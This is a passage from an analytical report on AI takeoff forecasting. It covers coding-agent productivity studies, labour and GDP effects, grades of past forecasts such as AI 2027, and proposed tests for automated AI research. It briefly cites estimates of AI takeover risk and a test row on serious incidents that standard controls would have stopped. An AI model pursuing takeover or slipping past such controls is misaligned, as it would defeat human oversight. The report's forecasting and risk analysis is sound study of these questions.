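where X is the amount of code and H is human effort. With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code can't raise it above 1.26. Agents can get round this ceiling only by taking over some of the review as well.

Users appear to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data don't show whether many of these apps are poor or people need more time to discover the good ones.

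The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may be where AI helps most. Developers may also have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy period, although checks with other coding tools suggest that this doesn't explain the results. Although far smaller than the 17-fold increase in code, a 30 per cent increase in releases is large by ordinary standards, since productivity across the US economy grows by about 2 per cent in a typical year.

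### Why engineers still have jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe software engineering as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, write it, and then check it and take responsibility for it. AI has compressed the writing step, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models alone won't remove the other two. They cite the GitHub study but mismatch its figures, comparing an eightfold rise in code with a 30 per cent rise in releases. The eightfold figure is for agents that work alongside a developer, and those agents raised releases by only 20 per cent, so the correct comparison supports their argument slightly better.

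Their argument depends partly on how much of their time engineers used to spend writing code. Studies from before coding agents put it at anywhere from 9 to 61 per cent, so coding is a minor bottleneck in some teams and the main one in others. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, engineers at the low end would get 1.1 times as much done, and those at the high end 2.6 times as much.

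Narayanan and Kapoor also examined companies that blamed layoffs on AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs, after an activist investor had demanded savings. New York State requires companies to disclose on a form whether automation was a reason for a mass layoff. By late May only one company had reported automation, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Executives seem more willing to credit AI in front of investors than on a government form, though some may have left it off the form to avoid attention.

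Hiring is a better measure, because companies can shrink a profession without firing anybody. The evidence on hiring is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. They report a finding by Federal Reserve economists that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Over three years that adds up to about 9 per cent fewer engineers than there would otherwise have been. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own businesses. Even so, the effect is substantial for a profession cited as evidence that AI displaces few people.

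The claim that AI won't replace engineers is also much harder to support than the claim that it hasn't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a kind of decision, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. This holds only while people make some harder decisions better than AI does, and proponents of a takeoff expect that to end. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms. That may be good advice, but it leaves open whether companies will follow it when checking becomes the most expensive part of the work.

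For AI research, the precedent suggests that a company could automate nearly all its coding and still be limited by the need to choose experiments and judge results. Research agents showed the same weakness in experiments. But a company trying to improve its own models can skip some of the steps that hold back an app. It knows what it wants, can measure much of it automatically, and doesn't need to find customers before it uses a better model. A gain in coding should therefore carry over more fully to model development than to the App Store.

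### Employment, GDP and revenue

AI has had little visible effect on jobs in the economy as a whole. The economist Jason Furman notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment when the AI boom added to demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to about June and found some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects overall. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

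AI's largest measurable effect so far comes from building the data centres it runs on. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, of which 1.3 points are above the earlier trend. Yet the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. When a company imports a $100 chip, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $100 of imports, so GDP doesn't change. Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which leaves about 0.3 points of domestic production.

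The stock market boom makes shareholders richer, and they spend more. Including this spending, Furman puts the total gain at 0.6 per cent of GDP and the fall in unemployment at 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is the result of one model. It measures the demand that AI companies create, which would be the same if their chips sat idle. This demand also makes the jobs data harder to interpret, because building data centres adds jobs while AI may be removing others. If AI had displaced 0.3 per cent of the workforce, the two effects would roughly cancel out and unemployment would look normal.

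Furman leaves the productivity gains from using AI out of this estimate and calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July, other economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) likewise saw only limited signs of a broad transformation. They proposed tracking indicators to see whether AI's effects spread from investment to jobs and productivity.

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's times twelve) had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Its coding agent alone reached $2.5 billion nine months after release. Revenue is better evidence of useful adoption than a survey, because customers have to keep paying. But a good deal of it comes from coding agents, so it mostly shows rapid adoption in a field where users can check the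 results quickly.

If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold each year from $10 billion, it would reach $100 billion after one year, $1 trillion after two and $10 trillion after three. The US economy is worth about $34 trillion a year, by Furman's figures, so the growth must slow sharply within about three years unless AI takes over a large part of the economy.

Most of these results would be expected under either view. Stable employment and small productivity gains are what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they also fit *AI 2027*, in which the leading company keeps its best agents for its own research. An investment boom shows that investors expect large profits, as they did from railways, but those profits could come with or without a takeoff. Revenue growth slightly favours the takeoff view, since tenfold growth at this scale is surprising if AI spreads at the speed of earlier technologies.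 But firms could be paying for better coding tools that never speed up AI research.

### Cotra's physical-technology yardstick

Ajeya Cotra thinks people now agree more about when powerful AI will arrive than about what it will do afterwards. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, February 2026) proposes measuring a takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The unit is a year of progress at the average pace of the past two decades or so, when people did the research. Cotra asks how many such years of progress these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work by 2028.

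For example, if the cost of batteries had been falling by 10 per cent a year, a fall of 27 per cent in one year would be three years of progress, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. Combining many fields would be much harder, because researchers would have to agree on a normal pace for each one and decide whether a discovery counts when somebody makes it in a laboratory or when a factory can use it. Still, Cotra's yardstick is a clearer way to state what people disagree about than asking when AI becomes "superintelligent".

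In a fast takeoff, AI first improves its own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then progress that would have taken people centuries arrives within months or even days. In a slow takeoff, AI's self-improvement also depends on improving robots, chip factories and everything else AI needs, so physical technology speeds up gradually, starting before AI can do all of a scientist's work. Many sceptics instead think AI would speed up research modestly, or would be needed just to keep up the old pace as discoveries get harder.

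Economic data are therefore much better at detecting a slow takeoff than a fast one. If robots and automated factories began to speed up chip production, the change would show up in output and prices, and sceptics would have trouble explaining it. During the software phase of a fast takeoff, the same statistics would look normal. Today's weak productivity figures are some evidence against a slow takeoff already well under way, but very little evidence about whether a fast one is beginning inside a company.

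Even after AI starts to affect the wider economy, its early effects will be hard to separate from ordinary variation. Suppose yearly productivity growth varies by about one percentage point around its average, and AI raises that average by half a point. Economists would need about sixteen years of data before the increase was twice the statistical error. An increase of five points would be obvious within a year or two, but on the fast-takeoff view it would come only after AI had automated its own research and other industries had used the results.

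## How past forecasts have turned out

Waiting for productivity data would take sixteen years, but many forecasts about AI named a month or a year that has now passed. Comparing those forecasts with what happened shows whether either view deserves more trust.

### How to grade a forecast

A yes-or-no forecast needs a deadline, a clear test and preferably a probability. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, a grader can check whether the events the forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance happened about 80 per cent of the time.

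*AI 2027* mostly gives expected values month by month, so its authors grade it with a pace-of-progress multiplier, which is the time the scenario allowed for a change divided by the time the change took. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario had the valuation reaching $500 billion in June, two months later. It actually reached that level in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2 divided by 6, or 0.33. If the forecast period instead runs from the start of April to the end of June, and the actual period from the start of April to the start of October, the multiplier is 3 divided by 6, or 0.5. Over such short periods, a few weeks can change the multiplier a lot.

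### The grade for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. They thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but often fail in practice.

Individual forecasts varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario forecast that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it had reached only 74.5 per cent by then. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

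The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with *AI 2027*. The forecasters later found an error in that curve. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from their own model at the time. Correcting the error is reasonable, but the published curve is the fairer one to grade because it is the one readers saw in April 2025.

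The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65 per cent comes from averaging over categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of them concern computing power, which *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* treats as less central to the pace of AI progress. Computing power grew roughly as expected. If all seven were exactly on pace, the other eight would average 53 per cent.

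The forecast that matters most for a takeoff, how much AI speeds up software research, had one of the weakest results. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup was much smaller than in the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Nobody can observe the speedup directly, so they were comparing one of their own estimates with another.

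By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace of progress at about 75 per cent of the scenario's, with a range of 70 to 90 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. They called the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies had not made themselves secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which barely rose in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

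The authors graded their own forecasts and chose the measures and weights, but they published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and result, so others can redo the calculations. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable and put reality about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay after six months means progress at about 0.83 times the scenario's pace, so the authors don't seem to have been especially lenient.

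Outside graders have also had trouble scoring a similar forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AI at the level of human experts by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates the other four as open or too early to grade.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

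Lifland and Kokotajlo use the multiplier to adjust the dates in the rest of the scenario. *AI 2027* places its takeoff during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The method assumes that progress, after a year at 65% of the predicted pace, will stay at 65% even once AI begins to do the research.

The forecasters' own dates have moved much more than that. Since early 2026 they have mostly forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder that *AI 2027* placed in March 2027. Their dates got later during 2025, and by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

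In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Part of the change came from new METR measurements, in which time horizons appeared to double about every four months instead of every five and a half. But Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, though no measurement can show which requirement is right. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

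The dates hardly changed in August, when Lifland and colleagues added methods based on revenue and on coding uplift, the part of labour uplift that concerns coding. Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. If uplift starts at 2 and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, but their agreement is weak confirmation because one person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the forecasters admit they may have chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

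Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but a median that moves by a year and a half in three months is a weak basis for planning. The same group moved its dates again in November.

### Forecasts that were too low

That move came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

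Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Someone who trusted the model should then have raised the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 from 4 per cent to about 29 per cent, and still have thought a smaller one more likely. Lifland and colleagues mostly accepted the estimate and looked for faults in the model, which makes sense if they had never fully trusted its 4 per cent. In August, Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model by making the forecast dates later, but if METR is right, the mistakes were in the other direction.

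The group estimates that a speed-up of 1.7 arrived after 19 months rather than the 24 in *AI 2027*, or about 1.26 times as fast. Overall progress was running at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, but the scenario was too slow on the one quantity that drives its takeoff. Three months earlier, the group had thought that quantity was well behind schedule.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, well below METR's central figures. But METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80 per cent of that, it made progress about 1.23 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range. Both misses are probably real, but nobody can be sure until somebody measures the speed-up more precisely.

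Cotra's forecast of time horizons should be easier to grade, because it concerns a published number. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of a horizon between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by December.

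In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the best public models at up to 27 hours. With their doubling time of 3.6 months, that would reach about 35 hours by the end of December. Taken literally, Cotra's January forecast, which Cotra publicly withdrew, was better than the March guess, because 35 hours is within the January range and far below the March figure.

This comparison is weak because METR changed its tasks in between. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 75 hours by the November report, almost three times what METR found. The new tasks may give lower readings, since the January change of tasks also shifted METR's figures for individual models. Or the 12-hour figure may have been too high, since METR got about 7 hours without its public tasks. Cotra's March guess also referred to the kind of task in the old set. Testing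 the same model on both sets would be the best way to find out how much the change of tasks matters. Until then, the January forecast looks roughly right and the March one too high, but confidence in both grades is low.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about particular feats AI might achieve in 2026, giving five an 80 per cent chance and five harder ones a 20 per cent chance. Cotra scored them in August, with much help from AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably also made a simple visual novel and produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps without writing a readable paper. It was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was doubtful that it could organise even a child's birthday party.

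Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. The count is less striking, since the forecast probabilities implied five of the ten feats by December, and between two and four had happened by mid-August. The results by area are more informative than the total, because AI was well ahead of Cotra's expectations in mathematics but not in organising events.

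In 2020 Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive from the computing power it might need, but underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which matters even more for forecasting a takeoff. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says Cotra predicted spending and chip prices quite well. But Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times. Cotra's low estimate came mostly from progress on an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. This one bad estimate was enough to spoil a careful forecast, and current takeoff models depend on several inputs that are no better known.

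### What a larger group of forecasters got right

A few famous forecasters may simply be lucky or unlucky. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast the end of 2025 about a year ahead. The first five rows are benchmarks:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
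| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench, with some too high and others too low. Its forecasts of real-world effects were much less accurate. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. Part of this error comes from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

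They also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expert training. Epoch AI points to a separate study in which biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated this ability, despite the superforecasters' unusually good forecasting records.

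Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines that could do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. They made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the other half, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected such machines later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. If accuracy on benchmarks were a good guide to who is right about long-term progress, one group should have done clearly better.

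The survey is not a clean test of the takeoff view against the ordinary-progress view, because its respondents probably included few convinced sceptics. The organisers recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, and nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040.

### The record of the ordinary-progress view

Advocates of ordinary progress have published far fewer numbers, so most of their claims need some interpretation before anyone can grade them:

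| Claim | Grade at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years (both camps, 2025) | On track |
| Before strong AGI, automation will speed up research, but not dramatically (both camps, 2025) | Doubtful if METR is right |
| The AI community is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Looks weaker, but too loose to grade |
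| Organisations will take a long time to change how they work (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Right so far, with no figure to check |
| 2027 will look much like 2025 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Not due, and too loose |
| AI won't replace software engineers (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) | Right so far, with no deadline |
| There are no signs of acceleration (Naam, September 2026) | Probably wrong, judging by METR's November report |

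Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about adoption have been the most accurate, but they are weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which also predicts few economic effects at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor did not forecast AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. That growth is the hardest fact to reconcile with a theory of slow adoption.

Kapoor has some claim to have been right about judgement. Newsroom America reports that he was not surprised by METR's results, but he said so after they were known, when that is easy to say. His coauthors' forecasts, written before the shadow evaluations, are better evidence. They were roughly right about judgement but wrong about engineering.

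"Nowhere close" is hard to grade because it has no date or threshold. If Narayanan and Kapoor had written in 2025 that no leading company would improve its models 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2026, that forecast would probably count as a miss, given METR's report. They accept that strong AGI within a decade would refute them. That is a fair test, but it may not be settled until 2035.

One of the clearest dated predictions of a slowdown came from somebody who expects AGI soon. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* observed that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base and could not keep that up once it took a large share of their computing power. As of November, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, so the slowdown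 had not begun. The prediction has another year to run. Sceptics could offer more predictions like this one, which gives a cause, a quantity and a deadline.

### From benchmark forecasts to a takeoff

Accurate benchmark forecasts show that progress on tests is regular enough to predict a year ahead. They are also evidence against the prediction that AI would stall in 2025. A forecaster with that record is credible when predicting that software scores will keep rising through 2027.

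A takeoff forecast needs two further steps, from test scores to real research and from faster research to research that keeps getting faster. A forecast can do well on the tests and still do badly on the first step. *AI 2027* was close to schedule on METR's tasks by its authors' preferred measure, but Naam calculates that its task lengths are 111 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times those in Google's, at 80 per cent success. This isn't strictly a failed prediction, because the scenario was forecasting METR's kind of task, but it does mean that a good grade on METR's chart is weak evidence of how much real work an agent can finish.

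There is almost no record to examine for the second step. *AI 2027* and its critics agree on much of what happens before AI automates research, so an accurate forecast of 2025 supports both views about equally. The period when their forecasts would differ has not arrived. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* expected that, even at the end of 2026, it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

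The closest thing to a direct test is this year's speed-up in research. If METR's estimate is about right, forecasters on both sides underestimated it. That is a reason to give fast outcomes more weight than most people did in the summer. It gives much less reason to trust the same forecasters' new dates, because those dates depend on the speed-up their model had just misjudged.

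## Forecasts that would separate the two views

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project returned its expected takeoff to 2027, the year it had used in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Such an AI would be better than the best human experts at virtually every task, so it could automate all white-collar work.

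An advocate of ordinary progress would give both forecasts a very low probability, and both can be checked in about a year. In July 2025, members of the two camps looked for a near-term disagreement like this and didn't find one.

### The extrapolations behind the 2027 date

Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations and a larger model of their own:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
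|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
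| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The index method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago.

February 2027 is very early. The group got this date by running its model with many settings and keeping the runs in which, by November 2026, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In a typical one of these runs, AI already had the research taste of the median human researcher in September. If the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moves later, because AI's help grows more slowly in those runs.

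The assumption about taste fits badly with this year's experiments. In the shadow evaluations, agents dropped sensible hypotheses after tests too small to be conclusive, which a median researcher would probably not do. But those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's internal models in September may have been better.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. If AI is speeding up progress by 1.2 times instead of 1.7, several of these dates would move later together.

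### Other forecasts now on record

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group moved in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that he sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that METR's finding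 and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month influenced him.

In the debate that Patel recorded, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected superintelligence the same year. He put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent, while Ege Erdil put it at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

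A panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave much later dates. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts for the year in which AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered before METR published its assessment. The panel's milestone is also harder in one respect, because a single occupation in which people stay ahead would delay it. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research quite soon and still give a late date here, but only if they doubted that automated research would quickly lead to AI that outperforms professionals in all the other occupations.

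In their 2025 joint statement in Asterisk, both camps predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* side agreed only barely, since its three signatories had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The prediction about science already looks wrong for mathematics, given the proofs of 2026, but both camps made it, so the error doesn't favor either view. The prediction about strong AGI has become much more useful for telling the two views apart. The AI Futures Project now gives roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI, which is close to what the statement calls strong AGI, will exist before 2028, while Narayanan and Kapoor still do not expect such AI.

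### A worked update

Suppose that METR repeats its Anthropic assessment at the end of 2027, and that the takeoff view gives a 60 per cent chance of an acceleration factor of at least 3, while the ordinary-progress view gives 10 per cent. A reader who starts at even odds can picture 200 possible worlds, 100 where each view is right. The factor reaches 3 in 60 of the takeoff worlds and 10 of the ordinary ones.

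If METR finds a factor of 3 or more, 70 worlds remain and 60 of them are takeoff worlds, so the reader's belief in a takeoff should rise to about 86 per cent. If METR finds less than 3, 130 worlds remain and 40 of them are takeoff worlds, so belief should fall to about 31 per cent. A result below 3 has a smaller effect because it had a 40 per cent chance even under the takeoff view.

Measurement errors weaken both results. If METR's verdict were wrong one time in five in either direction, it would report a factor of at least 3 in 56 of the takeoff worlds (48 correctly and 8 by mistake) and in 26 of the ordinary ones. That report would raise belief in a takeoff only to 68 per cent.

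A second test with the same odds would raise belief from 86 to 97 per cent if it were independent of the first. But two measurements of the same company over the same months are far from independent, so the second might add almost nothing.

Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement is a weaker test than it sounds. If AI has not surpassed every expert by 2029, a reader who initially gave the two men even odds should lower the probability that Kokotajlo is right only from 50 to 36 per cent, after a wait of more than two years. This assumes that Kokotajlo's "more than 50 per cent" means 55.

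### Signs that both views expect

Saturated benchmarks may be only weak evidence of takeoff, though people often cite them as a sign of it. In the joint statement, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought this could happen even on ARC-AGI-3. If the takeoff view gives this outcome a 95 per cent chance and the ordinary-progress view gives it 85, seeing it would raise a reader's confidence in the takeoff view from 50 per cent to 53.

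A stall would be much stronger evidence. On the same figures, it has a probability of 5 per cent under the takeoff view and 15 per cent under the ordinary-progress view, so it would cut belief in a takeoff to 25 per cent. Evidence of this kind can lower belief in a takeoff substantially but raise it only slightly.

The share of code that AI writes is an even worse test of the two views. It is already above 80 per cent at Anthropic, and a rise to 99 per cent would fit either one.

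Rising revenue also fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be at least as important as the internet, and the internet made companies rich. Revenue might separate the two views if the forecast specified a growth rate that ordinary adoption could not reach, such as another tenfold rise at a company already earning $100 billion a year. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, but a company that keeps its best models for research can see both.

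Erdil's predictions about games and laundry have the same weakness. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 expects it to beat a video game.

### Cotra's automation milestones

It is hard to tell when a superhuman AI researcher has arrived, because the definition concerns a choice that no company will face. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses a definition that is closer to a measurement. AI research is fully automated if firing all the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 per cent. Cotra calls the 25 per cent threshold fairly arbitrary.

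The essay also defines three milestones along the way. Take a company whose models gain 20 index points a year with people and AI working together:

- **Adequacy.** Without people, the company would still make some progress, perhaps 1 point a year.
- **Parity.** Losing the people would hurt less than losing the AI. For example, AI alone would gain 8 points and people alone would gain 7.
- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would raise progress above 20 points, because they only get in the way, as a human partner now does for a chess computer.

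Full automation in Cotra's sense begins at 15 points without people, somewhere between parity and supremacy.

A sector can depend heavily on machines and still be far from adequacy. In farming, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machinery. Without people, they would fall by 100 per cent, because nobody would drive the tractors. Similarly, AI could write all of a company's code, and research could still stop within weeks if the researchers left.

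In April 2026 Cotra expected this, but was not sure, and guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years later. There are six milestones in all, because the same ones also apply to AI production, meaning chips, factories and power plants. The production milestones matter more to someone who shares Erdil's doubts about a software-only singularity, since the supply of chips would still limit automated research.

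Cotra warns that adequacy will be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it. A company could test for it by giving two similar research teams the same chips for six months, one with people and agents and the other with agents only. If the mixed team gained 5 points and the agents gained 4, removing people would have slowed progress by 20 per cent, which meets Cotra's threshold. This trial would somewhat overstate what agents can do alone, because they would start with people's existing ideas and might get stuck only after using them up.

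### Nine tests

The table lists tests that could separate the two views. A threshold is marked "published" if somebody had already set it and "proposed here" if not. This report also proposes all the deadlines except the one for routine tasks. Neither camp has given odds for these tests, so the percentages are rough estimates inferred from what each has argued. They all assume no deliberate slowdown.

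| Test | Present value | Threshold | Deadline | Who settles it | Takeoff view | Ordinary-progress view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of METR's acceleration measurement at Anthropic | 1.9 | Factor of at least 3 (proposed here) | End of 2027 | METR | 60% | 10% |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement | Rated "High" | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months (published) | End of 2028 | OpenAI, with an outside check | 45% | 3% |
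| Progress when compute growth slows | Compute still growing severalfold a year | Index gains hold up in a year when a company's compute less than doubles (proposed here) | End of 2029 | Epoch AI | 50% | 10% |
| AI-invented training methods | 15% of the human gain, on one method | 60% on average, over five methods the model has not seen (proposed here) | End of 2027 | Epoch AI | 60% | 20% |
| Judgement-heavy research papers | 0 of 2 accepted | 5 of 10 accepted, with no human direction (proposed here) | End of 2027 | Kirgis and colleagues | 55% | 15% |
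| Anthropic's Level 5 share | 0% | 10% of research tasks (proposed here) | End of 2027 | Anthropic, with outside evaluators | 55% | 5% |
| Removing all technical staff | Not measured | Progress slows by less than 25% (published) | End of 2028 | A trial inside a company | 50% | 3% |
| Routine real-world tasks | No agreed measure | 99% of 1,000 everyday tasks (task published, figure proposed here) | End of 2029 | An independent tester | 70% | 25% |
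| Incidents that standard controls would have stopped | Most of the well-documented 2026 cases | Less than half of the year's serious incidents (proposed here) | End of 2027 | Independent reviewers | 20% | 10% |

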